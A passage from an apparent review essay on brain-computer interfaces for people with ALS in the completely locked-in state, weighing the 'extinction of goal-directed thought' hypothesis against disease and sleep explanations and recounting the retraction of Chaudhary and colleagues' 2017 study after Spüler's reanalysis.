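Other recordings showed that some people in CLIS were following what they heard. In 2003 Kotchoubey and colleagues tested three people with ALS in CLIS over eight to ten weeks. According to Silvoni, the tasks covered odd tones in a series, emotional tone of voice, the meaning of words, learning, and the intention to move. The researchers compared each patient's brain responses with those of healthy people. The first patient's responses indicated adequate understanding of language. The second had a few abnormal responses but seemed mostly intact. They found no brain activity related to any of the tasks in the third.

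Silvoni argues that recordings like these can underestimate a patient's abilities but cannot overestimate them. The 2024 test by Séguin and colleagues, which used streams of "yes" and "no", supports the claim that they can underestimate. All seven patients could pick out at least some of the drawn-out words when asked to count them, but the recordings from five patients showed no significant response to those words. The blank result from Kotchoubey's third patient is therefore poor evidence that the patient's mind was empty. The claim that recordings cannot overestimate abilities is too strong, since noise can occasionally look like a response, although it is much less likely to do so in several different tasks with the same patient.

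Deafness and loss of language are therefore poor explanations for the silence of at least two of the three patients. This supports the extinction hypothesis, which predicts patients who take in speech but do not try to reply. But a patient who was trying to reply and had not learned how would have produced the same recordings.

In a 2008 study, Fuchino and colleagues came closer to testing whether a person in CLIS does anything on purpose. They asked one patient to sing silently, think of words, attend to speech while different sounds played in each ear, and imagine moving. Silvoni reports that the pattern of blood oxygen in the brain differed from task to task. Hearing a sentence might set off some brain activity by itself, but it would not make anyone sing, so the simplest reading is that the patient was following instructions. One week with one patient cannot show what happens after years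 of paralysis, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that all voluntary mental activity stops on entering CLIS.

### Patients who can communicate and still fail

All seven of Séguin and colleagues' patients could still communicate by other means, so explaining why five of them failed to learn the interface does not require the hypothesis that goal-directed thought dies out.

| Patient | Cause of paralysis | Way of answering yes or no | Result with the BCI |
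|---|---|---|---|
| LIS1 | Stroke | Vertical eye movements | Chance in two calibrations, no test |
| LIS2 | Head injury | Vertical eye movements | Chance in two calibrations, no test |
| LIS3 | Brainstem damage after an injury | Vertical eye movements | 70 per cent in second calibration, chance in test |
| ALS1 | ALS | Head movements | 93 per cent in calibration, chance in test |
| ALS2 | ALS | Eye movements, not always reliable | Chance in two calibrations and in test |
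| ALS3 | ALS | Head movements | 30 out of 30 |
| ALS4 | ALS | Speech that a carer helps to interpret | 30 out of 30 |

ALS2 was physically the closest of the patients to CLIS, scoring zero on the standard scale of ALS disability, and used an eye tracker. After two failed calibrations, ALS2 was still eager to try the BCI, so the researchers ran the test anyway. ALS2 performed at chance over 20 trials. If ALS2 had lost the last remaining eye movement a week earlier, the same recording would have looked like support for the extinction hypothesis.

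Several of the causes Séguin and colleagues suggest have nothing to do with motivation. One man's facial spasm obscured the signal at every electrode. Ventilators and the pumps of anti-bedsore mattresses probably added electrical noise to other recordings. The task is also tiring, because the listener has to concentrate for about half an hour. When patients complained that the words came too fast, the researchers slowed them down, but nobody in CLIS could have asked for this change.

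Eye movements may matter even in a purely auditory task. Recordings from three of the five patients who failed lacked the usual trace of quick eye movements, which was present in everyone who succeeded. Earlier research has linked directing attention to one side with planning to look there. If the two rely on the same brain mechanisms, a BCI that asks people to attend to their left or right ear could be hardest for people whose eyes no longer move. Performance would then drop sharply at CLIS for a reason unrelated to goal-directed thought.

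An equipment fault accidentally created a test of extinction. After the tenth trial, the answers that the computer read back to ALS3 and ALS4 no longer came from their brain signals and were correct only at chance level. Both patients carried on for another 20 trials, and the recordings show that they directed their attention correctly in every one. Their situation was very different from years in CLIS, because an experimenter beside them wanted them to continue and they had other ways of getting results for the rest of the day. But it shows that someone can keep making a mental effort for a while on instruction alone.

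Later analysis can also find signs of an attempt in a session that the patient failed. When Séguin and colleagues reanalysed the data from ALS1, accuracy rose from chance to 87 per cent. It fell to 63 per cent after they removed signals from eye movements, blinks and other interference, so eye activity may have contributed to the higher figure. They also mention a 2022 study in which a person with ALS in CLIS used an audiovisual BCI and scored at chance. The recordings later revealed some differences between the responses to target and non-target stimuli, which suggests that the patient had been trying to do the task.

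### What seven failures are worth

A rough calculation shows how far the seven Tübingen failures should move anyone towards the extinction hypothesis. It is an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. Suppose that a person whose goal-directed thinking has died out always fails to learn a BCI. Suppose that a person who still thinks in a goal-directed way fails with probability f. If the seven cases are independent, the failures favour extinction by this ratio:

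1 / f⁷

In the test by Séguin and colleagues, five of seven patients who could certainly think in this way failed, so f is about 0.71 and the ratio is about 10.5 to 1. A reader who initially gave extinction a 20 per cent chance would raise that to about 72 per cent, which is a real shift but far from proof.

The answer depends heavily on f. Marchetti and Priftis cite estimates that 15 to 30 per cent of healthy people cannot control a BCI. Applying the higher figure to people in CLIS would give a ratio of more than 4,500 to 1, which would seem to settle the matter. If the reanalysed result from ALS1 counts as a success, f drops to four in seven and the ratio rises to 50. If f is 0.9, the ratio is only about 2.

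The figure of 0.71 may be too high, because each patient in the 2024 test had only one session. Silvoni points out that many people who fail on the first day improve with weeks of training, and a failure after long training would be stronger evidence. But 0.71 may also be too low, because the 2024 patients could all tell the researchers what was going wrong, and most could see. People in CLIS can do neither, so even those who are thinking clearly should fail more often. This second consideration seems to outweigh the first for anyone trained with a cursor on a screen, but less clearly for someone given a method that relies on hearing.

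The assumption of independence is more doubtful still. The seven patients came from one research programme that had relied mostly on one kind of brain signal. If that signal is unusable in CLIS, perhaps because patients cannot perceive the feedback well enough to learn from it, all seven would fail together whatever they were thinking. Let q be the probability that the method could not have worked for anyone in CLIS. The ratio becomes:

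1 / (q + (1 − q)f⁷)

If f is 0.71 and q is 0.2, the ratio falls from 10.5 to about 3.6. If q is 0.5, the ratio is 1.8, which would raise the probability for the reader who started at 20 per cent to only about 31 per cent. Testing more patients with the same equipment would barely help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/q. Seven patients trained with seven different methods would be much better evidence than 70 trained with one.

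Both versions of the calculation compare extinction with only one alternative, that the patients were thinking and failed for ordinary reasons. A patient who slept through every session would also fail every time, and so would one who no longer understood the instructions. Seven failures favour those explanations as much as they favour extinction. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what each patient could do with the same equipment before losing their last movement.

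## Patients followed from locked-in to completely locked-in

Three people with ALS learned to use a BCI while they could still move a little, and researchers kept testing them as they lost their remaining movement. If goals die out only because they bring no results, a skill learned in LIS should carry over into CLIS for as long as it still brings results. One person kept her skill for about two years after she lost all movement. The other two lost theirs, apparently while they could still answer questions with their eyes or mouth, so a lack of results is a poor explanation for either loss.

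### The man with the electrode grid

The man whose brain still responded in CLIS to tones and to the movement of his hand was 40 and had spent seven years on a ventilator when he came to Tübingen. In December 2007, surgeons placed a grid of 112 electrodes under his skull, over the areas that plan and carry out movement and receive sensation from the body. Before and after the operation, Ramos Murguialday and colleagues checked each muscle he might still control. He had lost the mouth twitch he used to answer yes, and a program that searched the electrical activity of his face for answers scored 51 per cent. In February 2008, he could still occasionally move his eyes, but his anal sphincter, which some doctors believed was the last muscle to fail in ALS, did not respond. He last answered with his eyes on 16 March.

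The researchers also asked him to imagine opening and closing his right hand, or flexing his right foot, for 25 seconds at a time. In some trials somebody moved the hand or foot while he imagined the movement, and in others somebody moved it without asking him to imagine anything. They ran two sessions in LIS and one in CLIS. Moving his hand for him produced a clear response in both states, but imagining a movement while nobody moved him produced no significant response in either. The extinction hypothesis predicts that imagined movement would weaken in CLIS, but the electrodes could not detect it even in LIS, when he was still answering questions.

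Adding imagery to the passive movement shifted the response towards lower frequencies, and the researchers suggest that the patient may have been imagining something even in CLIS. They still conclude that the loss of movement and feedback may end voluntary thinking. Their recordings give this conclusion little support, because they contain no voluntary signal from before CLIS that could have disappeared. The team also reports that many kinds of BCI communication all failed with him in CLIS, but does not describe most of the attempts.

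*Epidural electrocorticography for monitoring of arousal in locked-in state* (Martens, Bensch and colleagues, 2014) describes the same man. He had gained some control of an EEG-based BCI, but over several weeks his scores dropped to chance. The team had no EEG recordings from after the operation, so the drop probably happened at least three months before his last answer. He seems to have lost the skill while he could still, on some days, reply by moving his eyes.

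He also regained communication once after what looked like CLIS. By March 2008 he had gone more than a month without controlling his eyes. The researchers were giving him amantadine, a drug that had improved thinking in people with old brain injuries. Within four days of the first dose, the dominant rhythm over his left frontal cortex sped up from 7 to 20 cycles per second. On the eleventh day he answered questions with his eyes for about half an hour, which was the last time he answered. He indicated that he was not sorry about the operation, was happy to have tried it, did not want to die and wanted to live.

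The drug may not have been the cause, since he had always had good and bad days and nobody gave him a placebo for comparison. But after more than a month without a detected reply, he still had a preference about his own life. A defender of the extinction hypothesis can argue that a month is too short for goals to die out. In that case, something else had stopped him from communicating, and his slow brain rhythm suggests low alertness. *Assessing attention and cognitive function in completely locked-in state* (2014), which also covers his transition, concludes that his attention and thinking were at least partly intact while he had only sparse control of his muscles, and that only close monitoring could establish exactly when CLIS began.

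### Two years with a flickering light

A steadily flickering light makes the visual cortex respond at the same frequency, and the response grows when the person pays attention to the light. Okahara, Takano and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, used this effect with three people with ALS over 27 months. In each trial, an experimenter told the patient to attend to a small lamp or ignore it, and an electrode at the back of the head recorded the response for up to 30 seconds. An attempt to attend counted as correct if the response stayed above a threshold for four seconds, and an attempt to ignore the lamp counted as correct if it stayed below the threshold for the whole 30 seconds. The patient then heard the result. Median accuracy was 83.3 per cent.

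Only one of them, a 37-year-old woman (S3), entered CLIS. At the start she could answer yes by moving her eyes slightly to the right, but about six weeks later she lost all movement. Two doctors independently diagnosed CLIS. In several sessions the researchers also placed electrodes around her eyes. The signals were below 3 microvolts, equivalent to an eye movement of about a seventh of a degree, and did not change with the task. The four patients of Tonin and colleagues, who could still spell with their eyes, produced signals of at least 40 microvolts. Few other BCI studies have such good evidence that the user could no longer move.

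S3 answered correctly in 78.9 per cent of her 240 trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. She passed the threshold for guessing in 27 of her 40 sessions. Chance variation could explain the other 13, even if she was awake and still trying. Each session had six trials, and if five correct answers were enough to pass, someone with her average accuracy would pass about 25 sessions out of 40.

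A flickering light can evoke a response in the visual cortex even if the person has no goal, and Okahara and colleagues acknowledge that this response is more or less automatic. The instructions to attend to the lamp and to ignore it are about equally likely to rouse a sleepy listener, so S3 had to understand them to change her response on request. But she only had to attend for four seconds, and after many repetitions the word "attend" might have come to strengthen the response by conditioning. Even if she changed it deliberately, the experimenter had given her the goal.

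Her family's questions are better evidence that she had aims of her own. One was whether she wanted to give her father a box of beer, her first choice of Father's Day present, and she was to attend to the lamp if she did. Single answers had seemed unreliable, so the researchers used nine trials, and all nine answers were consistent with the same present. By chance, any particular pattern of nine answers would come up once in 512 attempts. A lucky result is likelier than that, because several patterns would have counted as a clear choice and the researchers used this method on other occasions too. At her average accuracy, she would get nine answers right in a row only about one time in eight, so she did better than usual here. If the answers were hers, she still wanted to give her father a present after losing all movement.

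S3's success fits the prediction that skills carry over into CLIS, but it would also be expected if goal-directed thought does not die out there at all. Her training history is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. She averaged one and a half sessions a month, so she had probably had only two or three before she lost her last movement. Her accuracy rose over the first six months, and she was in CLIS for most of that time. Silvoni and colleagues would accept her case alone as a disproof if she had had no sessions before CLIS.

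She also had very little opportunity to affect anything. Her 240 trials took at most two hours in 27 months. Calibration and her family's questions took more time, but for the rest of that period almost nothing she intended can have had a visible result. If that was enough to preserve her goals, about an hour of practice a year can prevent extinction. Defenders of the hypothesis could point out that she could attend to the lamp only when it was there, so this habit hardly ever went unrewarded. That would explain why she kept the skill, but not why she still cared which present her father got.

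### Seven years at home in Utrecht

*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who used an implanted BCI at home for almost seven years. Surgeons placed strips of electrodes on the surface of her brain in October 2015, when she was 58. She produced "clicks" by trying to move her right hand, and could use them to spell words or call a carer. At first she needed the BCI only outdoors, where her eye tracker worked badly. As her eye movements failed, she relied on the BCI more, and by late 2019 it was her only way to start a conversation. For 11 months from September 2020, it was on for 20 to 24 hours a day. When a carer came, she usually answered yes-or-no questions with the corner of her mouth.

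About six years after the operation, her clicks became less accurate. Her mouth movements were also becoming hard to read, so carers could no longer tell whether she had meant to call them. They stopped using the BCI at night in October 2022 and altogether in March 2023. In the following months she lost the last movement of her mouth and entered CLIS.

Her control began to fail while her calls were still bringing people to her bedside. Under the extinction hypothesis, people should have stopped coming first. Each problem could have worsened the other towards the end, because carers who doubt a call may respond less, and someone who gets fewer responses may try less. But the signal had been weakening for years before that. The researchers regularly asked her to alternate between trying to tap her fingers and resting, and the difference in her brain activity shrank steadily. For five years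 it remained consistent enough for a computer to tell trying from resting. Then it became erratic, and by the start of the eighth year it had almost disappeared.

During the same visits, the researchers stroked her right hand with a brush. The response at the same electrodes weakened less and was still easy to detect when she stopped using the BCI, so faulty equipment is unlikely to have caused the failure. Taken alone, this contrast would fit the extinction hypothesis quite well, because a person who has stopped trying to move can still feel a brush.

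Her brain scans make the disease the more likely explanation. Between 2015 and 2023, brain tissue, as opposed to fluid, fell from 82 to 58 per cent of the space in her right frontal lobe. In the right hemisphere as a whole it fell from 85 to 72 per cent, compared with an average drop of about three points in healthy ageing. The occipital lobe, which handles vision, barely changed. She had the BCI running day and night for part of this period, so a lack of consequences for her thoughts is unlikely to have caused the shrinkage.

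Vansteensel and colleagues suggest that cells in her motor cortex had died, that she could no longer sustain attention, or that her thinking had declined. She showed no cognitive impairment on formal tests in August 2020, about a year before the trouble began. A mental task that didn't involve movement, such as counting backwards, might have helped to distinguish these possibilities. Two of her electrode strips lay over the prefrontal cortex, which is active in such tasks. But when surgeons replaced the implant's transmitter in September 2020, they connected it only to the strips over the areas for movement and touch, so the implant could no longer record from the prefrontal cortex.

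Researchers have not followed newer implants long enough to see a decline like the Utrecht woman's. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports signals that stayed stable for over a year in three people with ALS and for over six months in two more. Her BCI was also working well at that stage.

### What late ALS does to the brain

The main alternative to the extinction hypothesis is that ALS, or the care people receive for it, damages what a person needs to operate a BCI. Many people with ALS have some cognitive impairment or frontotemporal dementia, and those in CLIS may be more impaired than average. Bublitz and colleagues note that abnormal eye movements in ALS may accompany impaired thinking and planning, and people with ALS enter CLIS when their eye movements fail.

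People who reach CLIS also tend to have had a fast-moving disease. Ten of the 11 patients Hayashi and colleagues studied had needed a ventilator within two years of their first symptoms. *Body weight variation predicts disease progression after invasive ventilation* links rapid weight loss before ventilation to trouble communicating afterwards. The Tübingen analysis of 35 patients therefore probably compared fast with slow disease as well as CLIS with LIS. Following the same person from LIS to CLIS avoids this problem.

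The best evidence that the disease itself differs comes from post-mortems in Japan. *ALS patients with ability to communicate after long-term mechanical ventilation* (Mochizuki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2016) describes post-mortems of three people who had lived with ALS for 29 to 33 years, nearly all of it on a ventilator, and had remained able to communicate. The disease had destroyed most of their motor neurons but had spared their other nerve cell systems and the tegmentum, the rear part of the brainstem. In the 11 patients who had reached CLIS, Hayashi and colleagues found much wider damage, which always included parts of the basal ganglia and the reticular formation, the arousal network in the tegmentum.

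Birbaumer and Hummel expect a "thought pump" in the basal ganglia to run down in CLIS. Damage there was moderate or severe in every patient, including four who died within about a month of entering CLIS. Disuse after thoughts stopped producing results could hardly have caused this damage so quickly, so if a thought pump exists, ALS can damage it directly.

These post-mortems do not show that the patients had stopped thinking. The tegmentum also contains the nerve cells that move the eyes, so damage there could leave someone unable to communicate even if their mind was intact. In six of the 11 patients, the disease had largely spared the cortex outside the motor areas. But four of the brains weighed less than a kilogram, while a healthy adult brain usually weighs about 1.3 kilograms. *Severe brain atrophy after long-term survival seen in siblings* describes a brother and sister whose brains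 had shrunk markedly about 20 years after their first symptoms. The shrinkage seemed to speed up ten years after they went on ventilators. In contrast, Silvoni and colleagues report that the man who learned to spell with implanted electrodes had no visible atrophy on a scan before his surgery. Brain damage could therefore explain why some people in CLIS cannot use a BCI but be irrelevant for others.

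Patients can also succeed despite signs of brain damage. S3 used the lamp even though scans found reduced blood flow across her frontal and temporal lobes. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues cite recordings in which all seven of the Tübingen patients in CLIS responded normally to at least one complex mental task. If that is right, severe dementia is unlikely to explain all seven failures.

### Sleep and the senses

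Disrupted sleep could also explain some failures with BCIs. Martens and colleagues recorded from the man with the electrode grid around the clock for 30 days. Slow brain waves, which normally accompany deep sleep, often began around midnight but also occurred during the day, and were occasionally absent for more than 24 hours. Turning him over in bed was enough to end them. Neither his temperature nor his heart rate followed a daily rhythm. He was most often awake in the afternoon and evening, so he might have slept through an entire session held in the morning. The researchers caution that slow waves in a damaged brain may not indicate ordinary sleep.

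In *Fragmentation of Slow Wave Sleep after Onset of Complete Locked-In State*, Soekadar, Born and colleagues (2013) report that deep sleep became fragmented after CLIS began. If that is typical, sleep deteriorates at about the time when intentions stop having results, so either change could cause a drop in BCI performance.

How well a person in CLIS can see depends partly on their care. The man with the grid had lost the use of his corneas months before the operation, so he could not use visual BCIs. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues attribute the loss to paralysis and "apparent lack of adequate nursing". S3's eyelids were just as paralysed, but her carers gave her eye drops or closed her eyes to keep them moist, and the researchers taped them wide open for each session. The contrast strengthens the suspicion that dry eyes contributed to the Tübingen group's early failures.

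Responses to touch also varied. The man's brain did not respond to a vibrating stimulator, while the Utrecht woman's responded to a brush for years. Soekadar's patient was probably the same man, which would mean that much of the evidence about sleep and the senses in CLIS comes from one person. Besides his diabetes, he had pneumonia and bedsores, which could have disturbed his sleep or weakened his brain's responses.

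### Separating disease from a lack of consequences

Four kinds of observation would help to tell the two explanations apart.

| Observation | If goals fade for lack of results | If the disease is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A BCI skill during the last months of LIS | Control holds while other movements still get results | Control can fail before the last movement goes |
| Better sleep, alertness or eye care in CLIS | Little change unless the person's efforts also start to work | Control may return quickly |
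| Complete paralysis from a cause that spares the cortex | Goals fade as they do in ALS | Goals persist |
| Two skills in CLIS, only one of which still gets results | Only the unrewarded skill declines | Both decline |

So far the timing suggests that the disease is the cause, because the Tübingen man and the Utrecht woman both seem to have lost control of their BCIs while still in LIS. But these two cases can't rule out that extinction would have followed if the disease hadn't ended their control first. The man also gave answers for half an hour after taking amantadine, which again points towards the disease, though this was a single uncontrolled trial.

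Studying people without ALS would avoid the problem of a brain that deteriorates during the study. A stroke in the pons can cause complete paralysis and leave the cortex intact. So can Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain. Many people recover from this syndrome and can describe what they were thinking while paralyzed. However, their paralysis usually lasts weeks or months, so their accounts could disprove only the claim that goal-directed thought dies out quickly.

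The most direct test of extinction in ALS would compare two skills in the same patient, and it seems that nobody has tried it. Researchers could teach someone in LIS two mental tasks, such as imagining a hand movement and imagining a foot movement, until a computer could read both equally well. Once the person was in CLIS, they could still answer questions with the hand task, but the foot task would have no effect. Brain damage, poor sleep and deafness should harm both tasks about equally. If only the foot task declined, and then recovered within a few sessions after the computer began responding to it again, extinction would be the natural explanation. An ethics committee might allow the experiment because the patient could communicate throughout.

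Such a result would still be about a method of getting things, and the patient might want them as much as ever. To find out whether wanting itself fades, researchers would have to ask people in CLIS open questions over several years and see whether they kept making requests of their own. S3's lamp could not have done this for most people in CLIS, because it needs usable eyes and handles only one yes-or-no answer at a time. A BCI for this purpose would have to work through hearing and give answers reliable enough for a family to act on.

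## The retracted yes-or-no studies

Between 2007 and 2017, two research groups, one of them Birbaumer's own, reported that people in CLIS had answered questions through changes in the blood supply to their brains. The journal that published the best-known report from Birbaumer's group has since retracted it, after an independent analysis of the data found no sign that the patients were answering.

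Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood than it uses, and oxygenated blood absorbs infrared light differently from blood that has lost its oxygen. A computer can estimate changes in the amount of oxygenated blood by comparing how much light of two wavelengths comes back through the skull. If these changes differ between yes and no answers, a program can learn to classify new answers as yes or no.

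### Singing for yes

Naito, Michioka and colleagues (2007), in *A Communication Means for Totally Locked-in ALS Patients*, made the two answers as different as they could. Naito's *A Method for Obtaining the Intention of Totally Locked-in ALS Patients* reports that patients did sums or sang in their heads as fast as possible to answer yes, and relaxed to answer no. A sensor over the frontal lobe tracked blood volume. The computer reduced each answer to two numbers, the size of the largest swing in blood volume and the largest shift in its timing, and searched for a boundary between yes and no.

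Birbaumer and colleagues noted this Japanese study in 2008 as an exception, with seven of 17 patients at about 70 per cent. Naito and colleagues themselves report an average of 80 per cent, probably for a different selection of patients.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain seven successes. If each patient had answered only ten questions, guessing would have produced about three scores of 70 per cent or more among the 17, and seven or more such scores only about one time in 58. But the program sorted the answers afterwards. If the researchers tested the boundary on the same answers they had used to draw it, the scores would be too high, because a boundary fitted to a few points nearly always separates those points better than it separates new ones.

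Despite its modest scores, the study matters for the extinction hypothesis. Singing as fast as possible to say yes takes deliberate, purposeful effort, which should disappear if goal-directed thinking dies out. But the study defined CLIS loosely, so it is unclear whether any of the seven people had been completely paralysed for long enough to test the hypothesis.

A later system uses the same kind of yes-or-no answer to find words. *A Word Communication System with Partner Assist* reports that five people with late-stage ALS, one of them in CLIS, expressed words of their own in Japanese. Each patient picked up to three of the word's vowels, and a partner then helped to complete it. Japanese has five vowels, so there are only 155 sequences of one to three vowels, and many words share each sequence. A partner who knows the patient well can often choose a sensible word from these, which is useful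 if the vowels are right but also makes a sensible word weak evidence that the patient's vowels were right.

### From W.F. to four patients

In 2014, Gallegos-Ayala and colleagues, including Birbaumer, described W.F., a woman with ALS who had been in CLIS since May 2010. They reported that over a long period she had answered yes-or-no questions, including some whose answers nobody else knew, through changes in blood oxygen.

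W.F. reappears as patient F in *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017), which *PLOS Biology* later retracted. Patient W in that paper is a different person, a 24-year-old woman with a very fast form of ALS. The team visited the patients at home and fitted eight light sources and eight detectors over the front and middle of the head. These formed 20 channels, each measuring the blood beneath one source and a neighbouring detector.

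In a nine-minute session, the patient heard 20 recorded statements, ten true and ten false, in the voice of a relative or carer. After each one, the patient had 15 seconds to think "ja, ja" or "nein, nein". The researchers told patients to think the answer rather than picture the words or imagine hearing them. Feedback followed, then open questions, as in the sessions Birbaumer describes in his 2024 review.

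The paper reports average accuracies above 70 per cent with feedback, but its results table shows that these averages cover only the days on which the patient scored above the threshold for guessing.

| Patient | No reliable communication since | Feedback and open-question days above the threshold | Statements on those days | Reported average for those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, 68 | 2010 | 3 of 4 | 120 of 200 | 78.6 per cent |
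| G, 76 | August 2014 | 4 of 5 | 80 of 160 | 78.8 per cent |
| B, 61 | August 2014 | 2 of 2 | 120 of 120 | 75.8 per cent |
| W, 24 | January 2015 | 1 of 3 | 20 of 80 | 70.0 per cent |

The figure of "over 70%" that journalists repeated was much less informative than it looked, because leaving out the bad days guarantees a respectable average. On a day with 20 statements, the threshold was 14 correct, and someone who guessed every answer would average 72 per cent on the days when they reached it. Leaving out the bad days does not explain why the patients passed on ten days out of 14, which is far more often than they would have by guessing.

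The eye recordings should also have caused concern. Chaudhary and colleagues ran the same kind of program on signals from electrodes beside the eyes. They write that it rarely beat chance, but according to their table it did so on 25 of 49 training days, including 12 of 17 for patient G. The patients may still have been moving their eyes, in which case they were not in CLIS, or the analysis may have been finding answers in noise, and either would undermine the paper.

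### Did it overturn the hypothesis?

Birbaumer said that the 2017 results had overturned his own theory. They contradicted his earlier conclusion that no one in CLIS could communicate through a BCI, but they may not have contradicted the extinction hypothesis, because he had designed the method to work even if that hypothesis was true.

In Popular Science's *Device reads brain activity to help locked-in people communicate*, Birbaumer says that a completely paralysed person's brain learns that "intention has no sense anymore", but a simple yes or no still comes to mind "like a reflex". Chaudhary and colleagues argue similarly. A person who has known for decades that Paris is the capital of France does not have to try to agree with the statement, so the answer might survive even if goal-directed thought had stopped.

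They depart from this position later in the paper, where they write that patients had to control the timing of their answers and suggest that blood flow may be easier to control voluntarily than electrical activity. Success would have been evidence against the extinction hypothesis if answering took such control, but not if it was a reflex.

### Spüler's reanalysis

Martin Spüler, then a computer scientist at Tübingen, downloaded the data the team had published with the paper and described what he found in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019).

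He first looked for a difference between yes and no at each of the 20 channels and each of 93 moments after the statement. That makes 1,860 comparisons per patient, so some will look significant by chance. *Appendix to “No Evidence for Communication in the Complete Locked-in State”* gives the smallest probability he found for any patient as 0.0026. To be significant after correction for the number of comparisons, it had to be below 0.000027. None of the four patients showed a significant difference.

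Chaudhary and colleagues had reported a highly significant difference between the "yes" and "no" signals. During the journal's review, they explained to Spüler that they had averaged each channel's signal over all the statements in a session, then over all sessions, and run a t-test on the results. A t-test compares the size of a difference with how much the measurements vary. Averaging over sessions first removed the variation from one session to the next. This left only the variation between channels, which was small because neighbouring channels on one head record almost the same signal.

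A small invented example shows how this creates an effect. Suppose a patient's brain responds the same way to true and false statements, but blood oxygen drifts a good deal for other reasons. The researchers record five sessions with four channels and write down how much higher the signal was for yes than for no.

| Session | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
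| 1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | −3.1 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 4 | −5.1 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The right test uses the five session values in the last column. They average 1.0 but range from −5 to 6, so t is only 0.47, and chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero about two times in three. The wrong test uses the four numbers in the bottom row. They also average 1.0 but hardly differ from one another, so t is 24.5, and chance would seem to produce such a result only once in about 6,700 attempts. Both tests use the same patient's data, but the second treats four readings of the same chance result as four independent confirmations.

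To demonstrate the error, Spüler took patient B's recordings, assigned "yes" and "no" to the responses at random, and applied the team's method. Because the labels were random, a sound test should almost never find a difference, but the team's method found a significant one in all ten shuffles. When he averaged over channels first and kept the variation between sessions, the difference between the true labels was no longer significant for any patient.

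A program can sometimes find a pattern that a comparison of averages misses, so he also trained one to sort the answers. He divided each day's responses into ten blocks, trained the program on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every block had been tested. Accuracy averaged 49.4 per cent and did not beat chance on any of the 42 days. The appendix splits the data more finely, apparently by listing patient W's 20 sessions separately, and two of her scores there pass the threshold for beating chance. Among 56 scores, one would expect about three to pass by luck.

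Spüler could not explain how the team had obtained more than 70 per cent during the live sessions. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary in the same issue, Scherer (2019) suggests that different settings of the sorting program were probably one main reason for the disagreement, and that the original paper gave too little detail to check this. Even if Scherer is right, different settings could not make the t-test valid.

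### The reply

Spüler criticized Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer for counting the 20 channels as independent evidence. In their *Response to* Spüler (2019), they object that they never averaged the channels together, and point out that their figure shows 20 separate lines. This doesn't address his criticism, and the figure supports him because the lines nearly coincide.

Their second argument is better. People in CLIS doze for much of the day, so a program trained on a mixture of waking and sleeping responses may learn nothing. They argue that it should be trained only on sessions in which the patient was alert. They also reanalysed patient B's data in three ways and got different accuracies, and admitted that they had mistakenly uploaded only 28 of patient F's 58 sessions.

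Sleep could hide a real answer. But the 2017 paper states that the team began a session only when the EEG was free of large slow waves, and that it left no sessions out of the analysis, so the reply proposes selecting sessions in a way that the paper had said was unnecessary. Choosing alert sessions is legitimate if researchers fix the rule before they see the scores. Otherwise they can easily regard a failed session as a sleepy one. The pseudonymous neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2019), in *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, found the reply so unclear as to be no longer certain which analysis the team had run, but was sure that it was not a valid one.

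The two sides also disagreed about what the patients' slow brain rhythms meant. Spüler suggested that they might reflect impaired thinking or altered consciousness, which would explain the failure of BCIs in CLIS without assuming the extinction of goal-directed thought. Chaudhary and his co-authors answered that ventilation through the windpipe could slow the rhythms by itself, since air no longer passes through the nose, and that all the patients had shown signs of mental processing in other tests.

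### Investigations, retraction and settlement

Spüler had raised his concerns with the university in early 2018. In June 2019 its investigating commission found scientific misconduct by two researchers. The University of Tübingen's *Untersuchungskommission stellt wissenschaftliches Fehlverhalten durch Tübinger Hirnforscher fest* (2019) lists four problems:

- The researchers had left out data without clear criteria, sometimes on the personal decision of the senior professor.
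- They had not disclosed the analysis script or a complete set of data.
- The paper gave results for days with no data. For one patient it reported 12 days, and the commission received data for eight.
- The analysis was faulty in a way that suggested falsification. A former member of the team had warned in November 2015 that a correct analysis gave no significant results.

The warning came four months before the journal received the paper.

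The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded some of the work, reached its own decision that September. DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019) finds that Birbaumer and Chaudhary had not filmed the sessions in full, although the paper said they had. It also finds that they had shown individual patients' data only in summary and had left out a large amount of data without making this clear, and it criticizes the data they released in 2019. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. It took no position on whether people in CLIS can communicate in this way.

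According to Scientific American's *Prominent German Neuroscientist Committed Misconduct in “Brain Reading” Research*, an independent expert commissioned by the DFG confirmed Spüler's findings. Birbaumer accepted that he had been unable to refute the allegations but stood by the studies. He said the team often had to stop filming to attend to the patients, for example to suction saliva. Neither the DFG nor the university investigated the other co-authors, including Silvoni.

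On 16 December 2019, *PLOS Biology* retracted both the 2017 paper and the 2019 reply. Its editors based the retractions on the findings of misconduct and noted that neither investigation had judged the underlying method. The authors refused to sign and said they would challenge the findings in court.

Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and they settled in 2022 on terms set out in DFG (2022). Both sides agreed that the DFG had conducted its procedure properly, and the sanctions on Birbaumer ended on 1 January 2023, more than a year and a half early. The court made no final ruling on whether misconduct had occurred, and each side kept its own opinion. The settlement did not reverse the retractions. When Birbaumer told a reporter "We won the case", the DFG publicly contradicted him.

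### Answering by touch

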